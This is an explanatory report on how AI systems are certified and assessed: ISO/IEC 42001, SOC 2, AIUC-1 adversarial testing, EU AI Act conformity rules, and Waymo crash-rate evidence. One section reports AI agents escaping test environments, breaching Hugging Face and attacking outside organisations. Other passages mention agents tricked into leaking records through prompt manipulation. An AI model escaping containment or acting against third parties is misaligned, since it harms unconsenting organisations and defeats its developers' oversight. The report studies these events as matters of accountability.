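A management system is the set of policies, goals and routines that an organisation uses to run some part of its work. Companies have long held certificates for how they manage quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). ISO's *Information technology* (2023), better known as ISO/IEC 42001, applies the same approach to AI. Any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI can adopt it.

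Suppose the vendor of the head-scan software wants a certificate. It first decides which parts of its work the management system will cover. Its managers write an AI policy and name the people responsible for carrying it out. The vendor then sets criteria for which risks are acceptable, estimates how likely each risk is and how badly it could affect the company, individuals and society, and compares these estimates with the criteria. It must also assess what its software could do to people, including through foreseeable misuse.

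Next, the vendor chooses controls, which are measures that change a risk, such as a rule that a radiologist reviews every scan the software clears. It compares its choices with a reference list in the standard and writes a statement of applicability, which gives its reasons for including or leaving out each control. Management approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk. The vendor then monitors the results, audits itself, has senior managers review the system and corrects any problems.

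A vendor that does all this conscientiously will probably make better software, but it sets its own risk criteria. It could decide that missing 3 bleeds in 100 is unacceptable, or that missing 10 is fine, because the standard sets no limit. ISO also doesn't promise that controls work. According to a note to its definition, they "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". SIST's *Information technology* (2026), a European edition from Slovenia's standards institute, adopts the same text, so it isn't a product test either.

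Forster, Schilling and colleagues, in *AI Assessment in Practice*, tried to fill this gap by building a certification scheme with CertX, a certification company. They analysed 38 standards, laws and guidance documents, and found that regulations and technical standards don't give clear instructions on which methods and metrics to use. They then identified 95 technical methods for assessing properties such as robustness and security. Their scheme still relies on the applicant to define the performance metrics and the expected performance, and to justify the choice of metrics. For a system that detects bleeds, for example, it is much easier for a certifier to find a way to measure the miss rate than to find a rate that everyone will accept.

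### From choosing a scope to yearly surveillance

A company can certify a single department or product line. If the vendor also sells a chatbot that books appointments, it could get certified with only the chatbot in scope and truthfully tell the hospital that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The standard requires "top management" to show commitment, but when the scope covers only part of a company, "top management" means whoever runs that part, so the chief executive needn't be involved.

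Desai (2026) runs Schellman, an American firm that sells these audits. In *Schellman CEO*, she warns that customers might mistake findings from a narrow assessment for a broader endorsement.

The certification audit has two stages. In stage 1, auditors read the vendor's documents, including the scope, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability, and decide whether the vendor is ready for a full audit. In stage 2, they check whether staff follow the system. They might pick five software updates from the past year and ask to see the risk assessment, test records and sign-off for each. If two updates went out without a sign-off, the auditors record a nonconformity, and the vendor must fix both the lapse and its cause. Someone at the certifier who wasn't on the audit team then decides whether to issue the certificate.

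A certificate normally lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit, and they audit the whole management system again before the certificate expires. If they find serious problems, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. Nobody outside the vendor has to run the software on any scans during this period.

### Who checks the certifiers

A vendor pays its certifier and can switch to another, so outsiders need a reason to trust the certifier's work. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), known as ISO/IEC 42006, adds AI-specific rules to the general rules for certifying management systems. National accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain, can use it to judge whether a certifier is competent.

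Independence rules bar a certifier from advising its clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk. It also can't carry out their internal audits, under any name, or outsource the certification work.

The rules on expertise are looser. An auditor needs a university-level education or equivalent training, at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and at least ten days of experience auditing management systems. Until the end of 2027, lead auditors can count three information-security audits in place of three AI audits.

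The audit team as a whole must know the client's technology and be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the part of the management system that failed. That standard is reasonable for auditing a process, but it probably isn't enough for judging a technical test of a model. For example, the outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 suspected that a test of RNA design understated the model's ability, and a team that only met this standard probably couldn't tell whether they were right.

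A certifier has some power over access. Before the audit, it asks the client whether any relevant material, such as source code, raw data or records of how well controls work, is too sensitive to share. If the certifier decides it can't audit adequately without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. The certifier can refuse to issue the certificate the client wants, while an outside evaluator at a frontier developer can at best publish a complaint about restricted access.

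### Reading Anthropic's certificate

Anthropic (2025) announced on 13 January that it was one of the first frontier developers to get an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Schellman, a certifier accredited by ANAB, issued it. An outsider therefore relies on ANAB's judgement of Schellman as well as Schellman's judgement of Anthropic. ISO didn't publish ISO/IEC 42006, its standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, until July of that year, so Schellman had only more general rules to follow.

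Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the legal entity as Anthropic, PBC. An Anthropic help page lists the certificate among the credentials for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the API that other companies' software uses to reach Claude. The page refers readers elsewhere for consumer products, including Claude Free, Pro and Max, so someone with a personal subscription shouldn't assume that the certificate covers it.

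It is less clear whether the certificate covers training new models or only running finished models for customers. That depends on its scope statement, which appears in neither the announcement nor the registry entry. Anthropic offers the certificate through its online Trust Center, and a buyer should read the scope first.

The certificate means that an accredited certifier found that Anthropic's AI management system, within the stated scope, met the standard. Anthropic's announcement lists "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" as one element of that system. A certifier can confirm that a company has a process for such testing, but a buyer can't infer from the certificate whether Claude passed any particular test, or how often it invents facts, obeys malicious instructions hidden in a web page or helps someone make a chemical weapon.

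The certificate is also not evidence for Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 falls below the CB-2 weapons threshold, since Schellman issued it long before Anthropic released that model. A three-year certificate will remain valid through several generations of Claude, and the yearly surveillance audits check the management system, not each new model.

ISO has tried to prevent this kind of misreading. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a certificate to identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and to state that it doesn't authorise the holder to label products, processes or services. A vendor can therefore advertise a certified management system but not a certified model. Buyers who see only a logo on a website may well miss the difference.

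### SOC 2 and the pressure from buyers

A SOC 2 report covers how a service company protects and handles data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, writes the criteria. Licensed, independent accountants use them to assess controls over information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). The accountant gives an opinion on the company's controls but doesn't certify them, though companies often call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

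Every SOC 2 report covers security. The company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, and it designs its own controls to meet the criteria. In a Type I report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. In a Type II report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, typically several months.

For example, the head-scan vendor might promise to cancel a departing employee's access within 24 hours. For a Type II report, the accountant could take 25 people who left that year and compare their last day with the date their accounts closed. If two accounts stayed open for a week, the report would list them as exceptions, though the overall opinion might still be favourable. The report would give the hospital useful evidence about who could see its patients' scans, but no evidence about whether the software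 misses bleeds.

US law doesn't generally require software companies to get a SOC 2 report, but their customers often do. A large company can't inspect the security of every supplier, so its purchasing department asks each one for a report and may write the demand into the contract. A start-up without a report risks losing the sale. Once it has one, it has to show its auditor that it manages its own suppliers, so it asks them for reports too, and the demand spreads down the supply chain.

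Procurement has thus led vendors to seek out auditors without waiting for a regulator, which New York City's hiring law didn't do. Not having a report hurts vendors immediately and obviously. But a buyer who only checks that a report exists gives the vendor no reason to pay for a rigorous one. Oliver complains in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that SOC 2 has become "a checkbox exercise".

### The allegations against Delve

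In March 2026, an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies get these documents, of faking them. DeepDelver's *Delve* (2026) alleges that the company invented evidence, wrote the auditors' conclusions itself, and skipped major requirements while telling clients they complied fully. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds that Delve allegedly sent customers to audit firms that approved the results without proper checks. The allegations concern SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard.

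Delve disputes the allegations. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company, valued at $300 million, says the audit reports look alike because they follow standard industry templates. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance.

Much of the evidence about Delve comes from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports. *The Delve Scandal*, a post by Captain Compliance, another compliance vendor, describes an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports that allegedly found conclusions written in advance. Oliver hadn't verified the allegations but found them specific enough to take seriously.

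Delve's explanation could account for some of the similarity. Many start-ups rent servers from the same few cloud providers and use the same controls, so honest reports about them would share a lot of text. Drafts may also contain placeholder wording. But using a template doesn't justify writing a test result before the auditor has tested anything. To find out whether that happened, an investigator would need to compare the dates on the conclusions with the auditors' working papers, which the public can't see.

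Even the list of affected companies is in dispute. Inc. names the AI company Lovable as a Delve client that was moving to a rival platform, but Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it isn't a Delve customer. Companies normally share SOC 2 reports privately, so outsiders can't look up who has one or who signed it.

Customers paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages that included a Type II report and an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, according to Captain Compliance. They then passed the documents on to their own clients. IANS warns that if the documents are flawed, the legal risk may fall on the companies that relied on them.

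Accreditation might have helped with the ISO certificates, but only if buyers had checked for it. Inc. reports an allegation that Delve used unaccredited firms overseas. A buyer who doesn't ask who accredited the certifier can't tell an accredited firm's certificate from a document anyone could have printed. Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, sees a broader gap between what such documents describe and what happens inside a vendor's systems. That gap exists even when the auditor is honest, because auditors only sample past records.

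### What AIUC-1 tests

An AI agent can send emails, change records or issue refunds on its own. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that one wrong action can set off others across connected systems, so correcting the model later may not undo the damage. A SOC 2 report could show that a company restricts its employees' access to customer records, but the company's customer-service agent might still give those records to a stranger who tricks it with a carefully worded request.

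AIUC-1 is a standard for this kind of product from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Schellman, its first auditor, lists the Cloud Security Alliance among the organisations that helped develop it. Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast episode with guests from AIUC and Schellman, describes the standard's six areas (data, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society) and a 100-page report that comes with the certificate.

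The biggest difference between AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001 is that AIUC-1 has testers attack the product. Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI agents to audit firms, received its AIUC-1 certificate in May. It describes testing with thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, and new tests of the agent's behaviour at least every quarter. Fieldguide already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type II report, neither of which required such tests.

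The number of attempts matters because an agent can respond differently to the same request. Suppose an attack makes an agent leak data once in every 1,000 attempts. If testers try it 100 times, the chance of seeing no leak is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If they try it 3,000 times, that chance falls to about 5%. Testers who run thousands of different attacks could still easily miss a rare failure if they try each one only a few times. Buyers therefore need to know how often the testers repeated each attack, as well as how many attacks they used.

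Quarterly tests are clearly better than a yearly visit, but still slow for the AI industry. Mythos 5.2 followed Mythos 5.1 within about two months, so an agent built on Anthropic's latest model could have changed substantially between two tests. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that periodic, document-based audits can't keep up with agents. They propose continuously collecting evidence from a system's own logs and tools and turning it into pass or fail results for each claim.

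Lupo and colleagues compared thirteen existing frameworks and found them too dependent on documents and manual work. Their own proposal reached "posture-ready", the top category they describe, on a benchmark they designed. Continuous monitoring would catch some changes that a quarterly test misses, but someone independent would still need to check that the company hadn't disconnected a log that revealed problems.

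AIUC-1 also separates roles less clearly than the ISO system does. Zeltser notes that AIUC itself accredits the auditors, whereas separate bodies accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. AIUC is also in the insurance business, so if it approves careless auditors, then at least until claims come in, more companies may get certificates and buy cover.

### The pairing with SOC 2 and the role of insurers

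On 19 October 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1 certification. The two organizations claim it is the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) presents it as an aid for accounting firms choosing AI tools.

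SOC 2 and AIUC-1 complement each other fairly well. A company that buys a customer-service agent would learn from the SOC 2 report how the vendor protects its data, and from the AIUC-1 tests how the agent responds to attacks. Purchasing departments already know how to ask for SOC 2, so the pairing could bring technical tests to many buyers who would never commission their own. Desai calls it a promising step but warns that better methods can't make up for assessors who lack expertise or independence.

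The AICPA is also revising SOC 2. O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, reports that the public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027.

Insurance could make the tests more credible. A certifier gets its fee whether or not the agent later causes harm, but an insurer loses money if it covers a dangerous agent at a low premium, so it has reason to want hard tests. It could charge more to cover an agent that fails some of them, or refuse to cover it. A firm that arranges cover but passes the losses to other insurers has less reason to be strict.

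How insurers use AIUC-1 results in practice is much less clear than the theory. The Zeno.FM episode discusses the insurance market Lloyd's of London and "synthetic loss data", meaning simulated losses that stand in for real ones. Car insurers can set prices from millions of past accidents, but AI agents are too new to have a comparable record. If an insurer prices a policy from simulated losses, the premium reflects the simulation's assumptions, so a low premium is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

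ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers must carry liability insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to their clients' turnover. This insurance covers organisational failures to comply with the standard, and ISO specifies that it isn't product liability. It is therefore unlikely to compensate a patient harmed because an AI system missed a bleed.

### Whether certified companies have fewer incidents

The best argument for any of these documents would be that companies with one have fewer incidents than similar companies without one. Anthropic's announcement includes no such comparison, and ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require a low incident rate for certification. Without that comparison, the case for the certificate depends on the plausible but weaker idea that careful management leads to safer products.

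Comparing incident counts could make certification look better or worse than it is. Suppose 100 certified vendors record 40 incidents in a year and 100 uncertified vendors record 20. The certified vendors might be more dangerous, or they might have found more of their mistakes because the standard required them to look. If the numbers were reversed, certification might have helped, or careful companies might have been more likely to apply.

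A fairer study would follow the same vendors before and after certification, compare them with vendors that applied later, and count harms per thousand uses from records the vendors don't control. Insurance claims could provide some of those records, because a customer who has lost money has a reason to report it even if the vendor doesn't. Claims data would leave out harms for which nobody files a claim, such as a missed bleed that the patient's family never hears about.

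## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Companies can sell AI without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, will legally require an assessment before certain high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, can be sold. For most of these systems, the company that makes the software will assess it, and the requirement doesn't start until December 2027.

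### From a legal duty to a CE mark

The Act borrows its method from European product law, which covers goods such as toys and medical devices. Legislators set essential requirements in general terms, and technical committees write standards that explain how to meet them. The manufacturer or an outside assessor then checks the product. If it passes, the manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. The mark is the manufacturer's own declaration that the product is legal, and some products can carry it without outside testing.

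The essential requirements for high-risk AI cover risk management, data, technical documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They are broad. For example, the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy but gives no figure, so a vendor and a regulator could have a long dispute over whether a system complies.

Harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive, are supposed to prevent such arguments. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each finished standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal if it reflects the law accurately. Authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the law. This "presumption of conformity" is limited by the Commission's request to the requirements each standard covers, so following a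 logging standard doesn't help a vendor show that its software is accurate. Vendors can also show that they comply without using the standards.

### Assessing software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that reads CVs and ranks applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch et al., 2026) explains that a system with a listed use can still fall outside the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs to a common format might qualify for this exception, but the ranking software almost certainly wouldn't, because the Act treats any listed system that profiles individuals as high-risk.

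The EU AI Act requires vendors to have their hiring software assessed, regardless of how much weight customers give its score. This avoids a gap in New York City's hiring law, which lets an employer escape an audit by giving the score a low weight.

The vendor then follows the three steps in Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, an online copy of that part of the Act. First, it verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. Second, it examines its technical documentation to assess whether the software meets the essential requirements. Third, it verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the software after sale match the documentation.

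The documentation might describe a bias test on 20,000 past applications, in which women reached the top half of the ranking about as often as men. This may be a poor test if employers interview only the top 5%, for the same reason that scoring above the median was a poor measure in New York. But the vendor decides whether the test is good enough, and no outsider has to look at it before the vendor signs the declaration, adds the CE mark and starts selling.

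The declaration still carries more weight than a sales brochure, because national authorities can demand the documentation and fine a vendor that broke the rules. But they can do so only after the software is on sale, and they need a reason to single out that vendor.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

A notified body is an assessor, often a private company, that an EU member state has designated to check products against EU law. Whether a system needs one depends mostly on why the Act classes it as high-risk.

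| System | Who assesses it under the AI Act | When the duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Software for hiring, education, law enforcement and most other Annex III uses | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system that fully follows harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric system that doesn't | Usually a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
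| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in cars | Nobody; vehicle law applies instead | No date |

The software that flags bleeds on head scans would be a medical device. Medical-device law normally requires a notified body to assess diagnostic software, so the hospital should eventually get an outside check that the software meets the AI requirements too. An employer buying the ranking software would not get an outside check.

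The provider of a biometric system can assess it without a notified body only by fully applying harmonised standards or substitute specifications from the Commission. A similar condition applies to manufacturers whose product law lets them assess their own products. Most of the standards don't exist yet, so if the duties began today without substitutes in place, these companies would need a notified body. Vendors of hiring software could assess their own systems with or without standards.

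Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*, the Commission can extend checks by notified bodies to hiring and the other self-assessed uses, after considering how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. It will struggle to judge how well self-assessment works if nobody independent has repeated a sample of the assessments.

Jacobs and colleagues also argue that the rules for products fail to take proper account of risks specific to AI. AI in a product counts as high-risk only if the law covering that product already requires a third-party assessment. Legislators may have exempted a product from outside assessment because it was physically harmless, long before it included a chatbot. All four researchers work for Germany's national accreditation body, which has an interest in more outside assessment, but the flaw they describe follows from the wording of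 the Act.

Other scholars, they note, object that notified bodies are private firms under contract to the companies they assess. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this for a few systems. If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for the assessment. It delegates the work to a notified body and can withdraw it if the body does it badly. The company still pays, but it can't choose a lenient assessor. The rule excludes AI in regulated products, so it will mainly affect biometric systems.

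### Why companies are still waiting for standards

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, to write the standards for high-risk AI by the end of April 2025, but they had published none by then. The first, EN 18286, was adopted on 12 July 2026, more than 14 months after the deadline, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It became applicable on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced this five days later.

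CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the standard a fundamental step towards compliance. The standard covers the provider's quality management system, so like ISO/IEC 42001 it mostly concerns how a company works. A vendor of hiring software can use it to organise testing, but will need other sources to determine how accurate or fair the software's rankings must be.

Other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment on a draft, only in May 2026. The logging standard was due to reach that stage in February 2025 but also reached it in May 2026, and publication is now due on 30 May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity standard has been delayed by about eight months and is due for publication in January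 2027.

Part of the reason is the amount of work. According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC has published 18 documents and is still developing 35 others. Countries and companies with different interests must agree on each harmonised standard, which then has to satisfy the Commission's reviewers.

AI is also harder to write standards for than most products. A committee writing a standard for water pipes can draw on long experience of which pressures burst them. Forster and colleagues found that existing AI rules are unclear about methods and metrics, so the committee writing the AI standards has to settle some questions that researchers still dispute. It also has to turn requirements about discrimination and other fundamental rights into tests that engineers can run, which committees rarely attempt for ordinary products.

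In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the development of standards. A draft normally goes through an enquiry and then a formal vote. According to *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with a positive enquiry can now skip the vote, and the committee will address the enquiry comments in the next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary. It saves time, but a standard could give companies a presumption of conformity while the committee is still working through known objections.

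Outsiders also find it hard to see how the committee reaches its decisions. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the European Commission about its role in the process, how transparent the process is and who can take part. The Commission replied that it reviews each standard before citing it. That review can catch a standard that misstates the law, but it doesn't reveal who argued for a weaker test. Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November.

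### The new dates and the case for postponement

Most high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July 2026 regulation moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also says the Act will take full effect in 2028. Many descriptions of the Act still give the old date, and the European Commission's *Article 43* page still shows the old text under a notice that the law has changed.

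These dates are fixed. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* describes an earlier plan to start the duties 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and no later than the present dates. The final law dropped the link to standards, so companies know when they must comply but not whether the standards will be ready by then.

The European Union justified the delay by saying that standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce the Act. It argued that keeping the old date would have raised costs and put the Act's effective application at risk. In August 2026, a vendor would have had no harmonised standard with legal effect. It might have paid to meet one interpretation of "appropriate" accuracy, then had to redo the work when a later standard used a different one. Authorities in France and Poland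 could also have judged the same software differently.

Standards are optional, however, and the essential requirements have been public since July 2024. A vendor doesn't need a standard or a notified body to keep logs or check whether its software ranks women lower than equally qualified men. Meanwhile, job applicants must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

The wait will be longer for some products, because the Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design changes significantly. Selling a single copy before then exempts later copies of the same design. The vendor could therefore launch its ranking software in November 2027 and keep selling that version for years without an assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Frequent updates may end many exemptions sooner, but vendors will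 have a reason to call their updates minor.

The case for delay is fairly strong for biometric systems and regulated products, because without standards their providers would all have competed for a few notified bodies. It is weaker for hiring software, whose vendors could have started with imperfect self-assessments and improved them later. The argument for delay may also return, because if the logging standard appears on 30 May 2027 and the Commission takes as long to cite it as it took with EN 18286, companies will have about three months to use it before the duties begin.

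### What the public can see after a sale

Providers must keep monitoring high-risk systems once customers are using them. This could produce the outcome evidence that most certificates lack, such as how often employers overrule a ranking and whom they hire. But the monitoring plan is part of the technical documentation, which providers don't have to publish. The Commission was supposed to impose a common template for these plans, but it will instead issue guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027. This gives providers more flexibility but will make their results harder to compare.

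Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. These incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If the ranking software unlawfully disadvantaged women, that could count. The vendor might not notice, though, because employers hold the hiring records and rejected applicants rarely know how the software ranked them. Public bodies that enforce equality law can get documents through the market authorities, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish incident reports, so an employer comparing two products can't look up which has caused more harm.

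Providers of most Annex III systems must register in the EU database and include the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use, which must state how accurate the system is. This will give the public more information than it has in New York City, which has no register. The public part of the database leaves out systems for policing, migration and border control, and the underlying test results stay with the vendor.

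A vendor that decides its system isn't high-risk after all must register too. The original Act required such vendors to publish a short summary of their reasons. The July 2026 regulation removed that requirement to save them work, so the public can still see that a vendor claimed an exemption but can no longer read its reasons. Vendors must still write a full assessment and give it to the authorities on request.

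### General-purpose models

Models such as Claude and GPT come under separate rules, which began to apply in August 2025 and involve no CE mark or notified body. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The provider of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

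Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice from July 2025 agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate these models, as well as testing them in-house. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. A public call that stays open for 20 working days can count as a sufficient search. Because the field has so few specialists, companies might find the second exception easy to use.

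The company chooses its evaluators and sends its safety framework and model reports to the AI Office. It has to publish summaries of these documents only where they are needed to assess or reduce the risks. The evidence therefore goes mainly to a regulator, and buyers have to rely on that regulator to review it carefully.

The code also requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). Providers must give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. The assurance role can go to the company's own head of internal audit, so this part of the code produces mostly evidence from insiders about the company's processes. Companies can use the code to show how they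 comply, but following it doesn't bring a presumption of conformity.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the model's sale in the EU. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that refuses the Commission access to a model risks a fine, whereas METR's access at Anthropic depends on an invitation.

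### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first big test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments in summer 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

In October, the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the agents had hit any organisations in the EU. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 6 December, the Commission had neither announced a formal investigation nor found that either company broke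 the law.

It may have trouble doing so because the Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers such cases. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies can reply that they were testing the models to identify those risks, but the organisations their agents attacked hadn't agreed to take part.

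If the exemption covers these incidents, the Commission's new powers will be weakest during development and internal testing, when Apollo Research expects some of the worst risks to arise. Outsiders would then depend on companies to report such incidents voluntarily.

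## Measured results in use: driverless cars and AI tutors

Under the EU rules, reports of serious incidents will go to regulators, who don't have to publish them. The United States already publishes such reports for driverless cars, and the largest operator also publishes its mileage, so outsiders can work out how often its cars crash and compare that rate with human drivers' rate. This comparison is some of the best evidence of real-world outcomes for any AI product.

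### What companies must report after a crash

In 2021 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The stated purpose of NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* is to get prompt notice of crashes that raise safety concerns. The agency mainly wanted the data to find defects and order recalls, so researchers have had to adapt it for other uses.

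At first, companies running driverless cars had to report any physical contact, even a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set minimum levels of property damage for reporting, closer to those at which human drivers must call the police. It also relaxed the rules for driver assistance systems, which need a human to watch the road. According to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, companies no longer have to report a crash just because the car needed towing. They must still report it if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the car hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user.

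NHTSA has enforced the crash-reporting order at least once. In 2024, it announced a consent order with the robotaxi company Cruise, which had failed to fully report a crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian.

Companies don't have to report how far their driverless cars drive. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) counts ten crashes by the robotaxi company Zoox between 2021 and 2024 that a person would probably have reported to the police. That would be an excellent record over 50 million miles but a terrible one over 1 million, and Zoox doesn't publish its mileage. NHTSA plans a rulemaking, listed by the Office of Management and Budget, that would seek comment on how to assess automated driving, and the agency expects to identify metrics for tracking safety outcomes.

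### From crash counts to crash rates

Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, publishes its mileage voluntarily. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo divides its number of crashes by those miles and compares the result with the crash rate of human-driven cars in the same cities.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
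|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Waymo had about 182 injury crashes, while human drivers would have had about 1,023 over the same distance at the benchmark rate. The figures include all injury crashes regardless of fault, and count injuries to people outside the car.

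Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers must count the same thing to be comparable. If two human drivers hit each other, police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. A collision between a Waymo and a human-driven car adds one vehicle to Waymo's total, so the human figure must also count vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first number as the benchmark would make driverless cars look much worse than they are.

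The comparison excludes freeways for both Waymo and human drivers, because freeways have their own crash patterns and Waymo has driven few miles on them. Crashes are more common in dense districts, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates from the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.56 and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. The national estimate may not fit every city, but Waymo's injury rate is below the human benchmark even without the correction.

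Comparing only severe crashes is another way around the problem, since people can't easily hide a crash that sets off an airbag. Waymo doesn't correct the human figures for airbag deployments or serious injuries. These crashes are the most comparable but also rare. The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on about three crashes, where 58 were expected.

Anyone can download Waymo's mileage, its list of crashes and the benchmark data, match each crash to its federal report, and redo the calculation. Outsiders can't do this for most of the test results in a system card. They still have to trust Waymo's mileage figures and trust that the company reported every crash, though a serious crash would be hard to conceal because injured people and police would know about it.

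### The company's study and an independent one

Waymo's own researchers wrote the most recent peer-reviewed version of this comparison that the company cites. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found significantly lower rates for all three outcomes in the table. The largest difference was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate was 96% lower for injury crashes (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%) and 91% lower for airbag crashes (76% to 98%). They sorted crashes into eleven types, and Waymo was not significantly worse than human drivers in any of them.

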